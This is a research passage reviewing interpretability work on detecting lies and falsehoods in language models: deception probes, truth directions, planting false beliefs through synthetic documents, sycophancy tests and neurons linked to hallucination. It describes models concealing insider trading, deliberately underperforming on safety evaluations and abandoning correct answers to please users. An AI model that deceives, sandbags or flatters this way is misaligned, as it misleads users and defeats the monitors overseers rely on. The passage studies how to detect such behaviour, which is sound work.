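Probes for instructed lies can score perfectly without detecting dishonesty itself. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on honest and dishonest responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject recognised lies about the others with an AUROC of 1.0. But the lies followed a common template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

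Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) designed their probe to detect an intention to deceive before the model has stated anything false. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person.
2. Insert the same reply both times, such as a sentence about the blue whale.
3. Discard the last five tokens, so that the hidden states come from "The blue whale is the" and not from the rest of the claim.
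4. Train the probe to tell which instruction the model received.

The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where models had a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. But it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later researchers found that such probes also flag fiction and role-play. The probes may be detecting a departure from plain factual writing.

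Natarajan and colleagues tested the same approach on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, with results ranging from 0.984 for lies told on request to 0.374 for a test in which pressure gave the model a reason to contradict facts it knew. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Training the probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on that test to 0.697.

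Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions accounted for 71 percent of the variation among 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts accounted for 2.5 percent. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing how they scored on the same data. They conclude that a developer should decide which kind of deception to look for before choosing a probe.

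*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and uninstructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B. The uninstructed prompts described situations that gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it had deceived. The cosine similarity between the directions for the two settings was 0.52 for replies that made something up and 0.44 for replies that left something out. Random directions would give about 0.01.

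Probes and steering transferred unequally between spontaneous and instructed deception. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98 percent accurate on instructed deception, while one trained on instructed deception was 89 percent accurate on spontaneous deception. On a scale from 0 to 100, spontaneous prompts produced an average fabrication score of 6. Steering towards deception raised this to 85 with the instructed direction and to 46 with the spontaneous one. For omission, the spontaneous direction produced the higher score, 88 compared with 76.

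Probes detected deception best on the tokens of the reply, but the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. The results suggest that the two kinds of deception share part of their representation, though they come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote.

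### Training that changes only what the model says

Training can change what a model says without making it represent the new claims as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure. The model took on the character almost every time, but its truth-probe scores for the figure's mistaken beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs only 14 percent of the time.

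A more intensive method, which included training the model on descriptions of itself as the character, raised the scores by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62 percent. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material causes broad misbehaviour. Its scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that models trained to state political falsehoods can still classify them as false, and that probes trained on unrelated data can detect these falsehoods.

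### Planted facts that look like knowledge

Training a model on documents that treat a falsehood as an established fact changes what the model internally represents as true more than training it to play a part does. After such training in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a truth probe scored most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false.

A persuasive system prompt also reversed the probe's judgements in most cases, without any training. But when a second model argued against the claim over four turns, models that had the claim only from a prompt often abandoned it, whereas models trained on documents usually kept it. A truth probe can therefore give the same reading whether or not the model will abandon the falsehood when challenged.

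Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test for signs of planting. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained probes to separate true from false using these and 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. So for the most plausible claims, the researchers found no direction that distinguished a planted falsehood from genuine knowledge.

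The model may not have rejected every falsehood that the probes detected. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one probe relied partly on features for how normal a text seemed. The experiment included planted true facts to keep the probes from simply detecting artificial documents, but some differences in style may have remained.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* looked for signs of disbelief in Qwen3-8B using a Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that estimates how an intermediate state will affect the final one. It measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers while the model generated text. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. Training the model on documents about one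 false fact removed this reaction for that fact but not for others.

The same researchers then trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact in the prompt before its document. The model then treated new false facts in that part of the prompt much like true ones, with little internal sign that they were false. With 10,000 training facts, it acted on a new false fact without citing the prompt in 86 percent of answers to simple questions, compared with 9 percent for the original model. However, it abandoned false facts when challenged more often than models trained on one fact at a time did. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts.

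In that experiment, the false fact came from the prompt but looked internally like one planted through training, which complicates dividing falsehoods into those from prompts and those from training. It is better to divide them by whether the model still has an internal sign that the claim is wrong. This sign often remains after ordinary misleading prompts, user pressure, instructed lies or light training in a role. Plausible planted facts leave little or no such sign, so they are closer to common misconceptions than to the other induced falsehoods.

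Li and colleagues' method could be used to test this division. Strengthening memory should restore the answer "Warsaw" if "London" comes only from the prompt, but should reinforce "London" if documents have planted it in the weights.

Some planted facts would probably fall between these outcomes. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept an inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

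## Whether one internal truth signal covers every kind

If a model's internal representations separated true statements from false ones along a common direction, a single probe could detect confabulations, outdated answers, misconceptions and lies without anyone needing to know how each arose. This would work only if the direction stayed the same across subjects and situations and every false answer fell on the false side of it.

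The second premise can't hold for every kind of falsehood. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, truth probes scored most of the planted claims as true. The probes would probably also miss misconceptions that nobody has corrected and answers that went out of date after the training cutoff. Researchers still dispute whether one direction covers all the remaining falsehoods, which a model has some grounds to reject.

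### The early case for a common direction

In 2023, *The Geometry of Truth* made the best-known early case that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly. Its evidence came from simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". One of its probes, the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, identified truth directions better than other linear methods did.

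Ravfogel and colleagues later proposed why a model might develop such a direction. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a model that registers whether a text has been accurate so far can better predict the rest of it. This reasoning applies to any subject, which would favour a general signal, but it doesn't establish that one direction would serve many kinds of fact.

Probes trained on a single dataset often did poorly on others. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes training probes on more than 40 datasets at once to address this. Using a wider variety of datasets considerably improved performance on new tasks, while adding more examples mattered less. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that a universal boundary between true and false may exist.

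### Detectors that fail on new tasks

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tried to detect errors in models' own answers. They tested four Mistral and Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, ranging from trivia and mathematics to film reviews.

The probe worked best when it read the hidden state at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". For Mistral's chat model, moving the probe there from the end of the reply raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

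Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but the researchers had counted a score of 0.3 as 0.7 because a reversed signal still carries information. A user who didn't know a probe's signal was reversed would get mostly wrong verdicts from it. The probes also rarely beat a baseline that used only the model's output scores for the answer tokens. They transferred better between datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific ways of encoding truthfulness.

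Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found much the same with seven datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but not to biology or mathematics. Training probes on every task except the one tested did not solve the problem, nor did searching for the best combination of the other tasks' directions.

Their geometric evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, but random directions would have cosines of only about 0.01, so a value well below 0.5 can still indicate substantial overlap. A small cosine doesn't rule out transfer either. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for three benchmarks from 50 examples each. In two small models, all the cosines between these directions were below 0.15 in absolute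 value. Yet they report that the direction from ARC, a set of science questions, was useful on related subjects in MMLU, a broad academic test. It failed on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions.

These results concern differences between tasks, not between kinds of falsehood. One set of trivia questions can produce confabulations, stale answers and misconceptions. A detector might therefore fail on arithmetic but still catch all three, or work on several trivia sets but miss every stale answer.

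### Patterns across thirty answers

Orgad and colleagues also classified the errors within one dataset, TriviaQA. They sampled 30 answers to each question, grouped the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to predict the pattern from the hidden states of a single answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models.

| Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
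| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Right answer and a wrong one about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Hidden states therefore contain information about how a model would answer if asked again. But the patterns describe only behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. A model could name Tuchel as PSG's coach 30 times whether it had learned this from old articles or planted ones.

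The probes did well when the model's answers varied and poorly when it repeated the same wrong answer. Uncertainty could explain much of this difference, because a model's internal state is usually different when many answers are possible than when one is much more likely than the rest. A repeated error looks more like a repeated correct answer, and a universal truth signal would be most useful for telling those two apart.

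Orgad and colleagues also used a truthfulness probe to choose among the 30 answers. For some patterns, this raised the accuracy of Mistral's chat model by 30 to 40 percentage points over its usual method. The gains were large when one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once. The hidden states could help identify a right answer that the model rarely gave, at least when the probe was trained on the same kind of question.

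### Five types of truth and two types of lying

Ying and colleagues proposed that both sides were partly right. According to their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", a model has some truth directions that work almost everywhere, some that work for a few kinds of statement, and some that work for only one. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than most in this literature, using five types of truth:

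- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100 °C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical: judgements of whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong.

Another model generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, in true and false versions. The ethical set had 4,000 examples from an existing dataset.

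They also built two tests of lying. For sycophancy, they asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert favouring a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest case, the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe could not tell lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

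The other test reversed the usual link between falsehood and dishonesty. Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted true ones as lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
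| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Either kind of lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | Close to the best single probe |

The failure on sycophancy matters most because users do encounter this kind of falsehood. It persisted when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, so the lies in that version were false statements as well as changes of answer. Format may explain part of the failure, because the replies named an option by its letter, whereas most training statements spelled out a claim.

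The AUROC of 0.28 is weaker evidence against a shared truth signal than it looks, because the probe was trained on expectation-inverted lying, where true statements are labeled "lie". If the probe learns anything about factual truth from these examples, it will rank ordinary statements backwards. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.72, so it apparently learned something related to truth, with the wrong sign.

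The score of 0.55 in the opposite direction is harder to explain. A probe that tracked only factual truth should have scored close to 0, because the labels were reversed. The near-chance score suggests that the instruction to act dishonestly disturbed the signal itself. But the "lies" in this test are true sentences, so a probe that misses them hasn't failed to detect falsehood.

### How a probe can miss a shared direction

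Two kinds of falsehood can share a common direction even when a probe trained on one does poorly on the other. A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may be a mixture of a general signal and a stronger local one. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first, g, is positive for honest statements and negative for false ones in both factual statements and replies to a user who applies pressure. The second, a, tracks truth only in factual statements and varies for other reasons under pressure. A probe trained on factual statements may rely mostly on a and fail under pressure, even though g would work in both settings.

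| Statement | (g, a) | Probe trained on facts (g + 3a) | Probe that reads only g |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| False fact | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Honest reply under pressure | (1, 2) | 7 | 1 |
| Honest reply under pressure | (1, −1) | −2 | 1 |
| Sycophantic reply | (−1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Sycophantic reply | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The probe trained on facts perfectly separates true factual statements from false ones. Under pressure, however, it scores an honest reply above a sycophantic one in only two of the four possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The general signal, g, would have separated both kinds perfectly, but the probe gave more weight to a. Training on both kinds together would show that only g works for both.

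Ying and colleagues got this result when they trained on all kinds at once. They also found more than one general direction by training a joint probe, removing its direction from the hidden states, training another, and repeating this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on a test of lying about insider trading. The next few directions also worked across all the kinds. After removing the general directions and those shared by several kinds, they still found directions that worked for one kind and were close to chance on the rest.

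A probe trained jointly on several kinds of falsehood can succeed even if the model has no common representation of truth. Suppose facts differ only in x, with true ones at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while replies under pressure differ only in y, with honest ones at (0, 1) and sycophantic ones at (0, −1). A probe that adds x and y gives 1 to every true or honest example and −1 to every false or sycophantic one, even though the two kinds of falsehood have no direction in common. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions could be sums of this sort. In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, adding up the separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on every task.

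Testing the probe on a kind of falsehood it wasn't trained on would help tell these possibilities apart, because only a shared direction should still work, not a sum of separate ones. When Azizian and colleagues tested on tasks left out of training, performance dropped substantially, though their six training tasks were far less varied than the 40 datasets that had given better results. Developers can't collect examples of every future kind of deception, so Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as varied as possible without assuming that it covers everything.

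### Effects of chat training and steering

Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when Ying and colleagues constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

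They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish that, because chat training changes many things at once, and the shift could be a result of the new behaviour or a separate effect of the training. The shift also doesn't mean that the model processes sycophancy in separate components, because Pandey found shared attention heads.

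Steering gave another reason to doubt that the general direction plays a central role. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised this difference by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the right answer gained about 5 percent in the first case and lost about 7 percent in the second. Neither change is large, and steering had almost no effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

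### What else truth probes pick up

A probe can seem to detect truth on one set of statements while detecting something simpler. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes between layers 4 and 10 scored false statements above true ones almost every time (AUROC near 0). Probes that detected whether the city and country match would produce this result, because a match makes the negated statement false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms.

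Probes also transferred poorly from easier statements to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about how many of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But with such a question in the prompt, probes trained on one-step arithmetic classified the statements about cities perfectly, so two different tasks can share a direction, at least while the model is checking a statement.

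How well a model's hidden states separate true statements from false ones also depends on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered them to sound like Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so they were testing the hidden states and not just whether an old probe could handle new text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. It fell as the statements became less similar to the model's training text. They estimated this similarity from how well the model could predict the statements.

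The largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, lost its separation between true and false statements fastest. When Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models whether each statement was true, the larger ones held up slightly better, so the largest may have kept some of the information in a form that the probes missed. Some alterations may also have made names unrecognisable, which would prevent the model from recalling the fact. Even so, a detector tested on cleanly written sentences could do much worse on the messages people type.

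Shortcuts in a probe's training data, such as answer length, can also hide a signal that would transfer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training a probe to detect whether that word was right. Correct answers were followed by "True" as often as by "False", and so were wrong answers, so neither answer length nor the added word alone could help the probe.

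In Gemma-2-2B, this probe scored 0.76 on TriviaQA and a conventional one scored 0.77, after both had been trained on that dataset. On two other question sets, the new probe scored 0.74 and 0.65, while the conventional one scored 0.65 and 0.54. The new probe also transferred better in most tests on two other small models. The comparison isn't exact because the probes read different tokens. The three datasets also contain only factual questions. Bhandari and colleagues used small neural networks as probes, which generally did better than linear ones, so some of the signal that transfers may not lie along a single direction.

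### Two pathways to a verdict

Even within factual questions, a truth probe may rely on different information for different answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied this in 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. A preliminary measure of how much the question influenced a probe's verdict had two peaks, one of them near zero. To separate the two groups, they used attention blocking:

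1. Give the probe a question and the model's answer, such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and "It is Columbia", and record whether it classes the answer as right or wrong.
2. Block attention from the key words "capital" and "South Carolina" to all later tokens, at every layer up to the one the probe reads.
3. Call the case question-anchored if the verdict changes and answer-anchored if it doesn't.

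Blocking random words in the question had much less effect. Luo and colleagues also kept correct answers but swapped the subject of each question for one from another question. "Columbia" would then be a wrong answer, so a detector that compares answers with questions should change its verdict. The verdict changed far more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. When they removed the question altogether, the verdicts in answer-anchored cases barely changed.

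These tests support each other less than they seem to, because they all interfere with the same information. But the replacement test is still informative about the answer-anchored pathway. If the probe still classifies "Columbia" as correct after the question changes to another state, its output doesn't depend on whether the answer fits the question. It may depend on how typical or specific the answer looks, which can predict errors without representing truth.

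Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to be about better-known subjects. The models also indicated more often that they could answer those questions. Luo and colleagues conclude that the question-anchored pathway dominates when a model has the relevant knowledge and the answer-anchored pathway dominates when it doesn't.

The way the cases were sorted could explain part of the difference in accuracy. Suppose a probe tends to return "wrong" whenever it receives no information about the subject. Blocking the key words would then mostly change verdicts of "right", which a decent probe gives mainly to correct answers. The link with well-known subjects could arise in the same way, because models answer more questions about them correctly. Checking whether verdicts changed from "right" to "wrong" as often as from "wrong" to "right" would help rule this out.

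Another probe could predict the pathway from the original hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 across three of the models. Luo and colleagues describe this as self-awareness, but a probe that detected how well known the subject is could probably make many of the same predictions. Distinguishing the pathways is still useful for detecting errors. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, Luo and colleagues raised the error-detection AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75 by using a separate probe for each pathway. Adjusting the attention from the answer to the question according to the predicted pathway raised it to 0.79.

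### Whether the pathways match familiar categories

The pathways describe how a probe classifies answers, both correct and wrong. Cheang and colleagues also blocked attention from the subject, but they measured the change in the model's own prediction. An error could depend heavily on the subject in one test and not in the other. For example, a model might name Chicago because of what it learned about Obama, while the probe's output depends only on the word "Chicago".

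Luo and colleagues did not sort errors by origin, so any match with the familiar categories is a prediction. Invented answers about obscure people should mostly be answer-anchored, because the model has little information about the subject to pass on. An outdated answer about PSG's coach should more often be question-anchored, as should the correct answer, "Luis Enrique", and common misconceptions. A made-up paper attributed to Andrej Karpathy would probably be question-anchored too, even though most users would call it a confabulation.

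The pathways therefore seem to correspond more closely to what the model has learned about a subject than to any category a user could recognise. Even a question-anchored verdict may be unreliable, because probes detected associated hallucinations poorly. Stale answers may also need their own detector, because the drift probe's scores were almost unrelated to a correctness probe's.

Researchers could use the dated records from Elbadry and colleagues to test directly whether the pathways reflect more than how well known a subject is. They would pair stale answers with invented ones about equally well-known subjects and block the key words in both. Fame would be enough to explain the difference in pathways if it disappeared under these conditions, but not if it remained.

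## Whether one shared failure lies beneath them all

Different kinds of falsehood could share one underlying failure even if models have no single truth signal. The failure would be in how a model uses its information, with the model answering when it should decline, correct the user or express doubt. Inventing a birthday, naming a former coach as the current one and accepting a user's false claim would then all come from one tendency to give people what they ask for.

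Two claims support the view that one shared failure lies beneath all AI falsehoods. One is that training rewards guessing, whatever the reason for a model's ignorance. The other is that a small set of neurons carries a general tendency to comply. If both are right, weakening those neurons should reduce every kind of falsehood.

### How scoring rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in an exam because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Suppose two models take a test of 100 one-point questions. Both answer 60 correctly, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 25 percent chance of being right. One model leaves those 40 blank, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. The table shows their scores under different penalties for wrong answers.

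| Points lost per wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Without a penalty for false answers, the guessing model scores higher despite giving 30 of them. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t, so a threshold of 75 percent requires a penalty of 3 points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

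Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Training experiments confirm that the reward affects how often a model guesses. When *KARL* (2026) rewarded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only for correct answers, accuracy improved but refusals disappeared. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded an expression of uncertainty as much as a correct answer, and the model then declined 55 percent of the questions in PopQA. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that even moderate credit for "I don't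 know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

The pressure begins before anyone scores a model's answers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none:

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here m is the share of responses that would be misclassified if someone used the model's probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong responses to a question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If m is 10 percent and δ is zero, the model's error rate must be at least 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19 percent.

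For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on a base model's error rate depends on the share of them that the training text mentions only once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A finished product could avoid these errors by looking up answers in a database and otherwise responding "I don't know", but its output would be a poor imitation of ordinary text.

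### What a shared incentive leaves open

A reward depends only on a model's answers, whatever computation produced them. One model might learn to guess through a single change that makes all refusals less likely. Another might learn separate habits for people, dates and places. If both gave the same answers, they would get the same score, so we can't use the training argument to tell which kind of model we have. Kazei's results suggest that the habits can be separate, because Qwen declined many questions about recent events but none about obscure older events.

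The theory from Kalai and colleagues also gives several separate statistical causes for wrong answers. A fact such as a birthday may be missing from the training data. A model may represent the problem badly. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because models process tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters harder. A question may also differ too much from the training text, or the text itself may be false.

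Penalizing wrong answers would discourage low-confidence guesses more than confident mistakes. A model with 30 percent confidence in a birthday should decline to answer if a wrong answer loses 1 point. But if it had learned from its sources that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and was 95 percent confident, it should still answer "Sydney" even if a wrong answer loses 3 points. Training may be responsible for both errors, but the model had reason to withhold only the birthday.

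### Neurons that predict wrong answers

The best-known evidence for a shared internal mechanism comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They looked for individual neurons, the units inside MLP layers, that contribute more to wrong answers than to correct ones. They selected them as follows:

1. Ask the model each TriviaQA question ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly, without ever declining.
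2. Mark the tokens that state the answer, leaving out words such as "The answer is".
3. Measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output at those tokens, and separately at the other tokens.
4. Train a linear classifier to recognise the answer tokens of wrong replies, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

The contribution in the third step is

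contribution of neuron j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

where h_j is what the neuron adds to the MLP's output and h is the whole output. In every model, the selected neurons made up less than 0.1 percent of the total.

Gao and colleagues then tested the classifiers on new questions, including some about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives their accuracy in percent on balanced sets of right and wrong replies. The figures in brackets are for classifiers built from the same number of random neurons.

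| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

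In five of the six models, neurons chosen for errors on real trivia also helped to detect answers about invented things, which is evidence that the two have something in common. Llama-3.1-8B is a clear exception, because its chosen neurons did worse than both chance and randomly selected neurons from the same model, although Gao and colleagues describe the detection as robust across all the scenarios.

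The questions about invented entities may also be an easier test than they seem. A good reply to a question about a medicine that doesn't exist must decline or point out the problem, so a classifier could succeed by telling answers from refusals. A classifier using random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 81 percent on this test, which suggests that the two kinds of reply differ in many obvious ways.

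### From wrong answers to compliance

Gao and colleagues propose that the neurons carry "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four behaviours:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- following a misleading passage, such as one with false claims about Marie Curie
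- abandoning a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right"
- helping with a harmful request, such as one for instructions on making a weapon

All four generally became more common as the factor increased. On average, compliance rose by about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the full range. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell.

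This is the strongest evidence for a shared failure, because one intervention changed several behaviours in the same direction. But three of the four tests measure whether the model objects to what the user says or requests. Anything that made objections less likely would raise compliance on all three, even if accepting a false premise and accepting a harmful request had different internal causes. In the test with misleading passages, the prompt asks for an answer based on the passage, so a model that repeats its false claim has arguably done what the user wanted.

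The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and chat training had changed the neurons' weights relatively little. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons originate in pretraining, which rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. This fits the mathematical argument about pretraining, but the name "over-compliance" doesn't suit base models, which haven't been trained to follow users' instructions. In those models, the neurons more likely promote a plausible continuation. After chat training, the model could use the same neurons when responding to requests.

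Other evidence suggests that compliance has several parts. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared sycophancy with failures to refuse. Intervening on failures to refuse mainly restored one specific pathway, whereas sycophancy seemed to involve a broader weakening of control and was harder to change. In Gemma2-2B, steering lowered the sycophancy rate only from 59.1 to 57.3 percent in one setting and from 28.4 to 26.4 percent in another.

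### The same method in six domains

If the neurons reflect a general failure, a classifier trained on one domain should work on others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this with five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They trained a classifier on each domain and tested it on all six. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 on the training domain to 0.563 on the others, with a large drop in every model.

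Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. This is evidence against a universal hallucination detector, but not all of their tasks involve recalling facts. In the finance task, the model judges whether a sentence about a company is positive or negative, and in the code task, it judges whether a program has a security flaw. A model that misjudges the tone of a sentence hasn't made up a fact, so a detector of made-up facts could reasonably miss the error.

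The format of the tasks probably matters as well. Transfer was best between law and science (0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other). Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but the law and science tests are also both multiple-choice.

Format could even explain results far below chance, such as the AUROC of 0.21 when a classifier trained on code judged moral questions in one model. Each task has two possible answers. If the model's errors were mostly "yes" answers on code and mostly "no" answers on moral questions, a classifier that detected "yes" would pick out errors on code but correct answers on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi instead see the low scores as a sign that the error signals in the two domains oppose each other.

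They also tried to change the error rate directly by scaling the neurons in three models and testing them on 200 new questions per domain. Turning the neurons off changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points within a domain, and no setting changed it by as much as one point. They note that Gao and colleagues had measured compliance, not factual accuracy. The neurons might therefore influence whether a model goes along with a user but have little effect on whether its facts are right.

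### Why the selection is partly arbitrary

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. Detection worked again, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on Natural Questions. Classifiers also transferred between these three datasets, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.87. The signal therefore seems to generalise among factual questions, even if it doesn't extend to judging the tone of a sentence or the security of a program.

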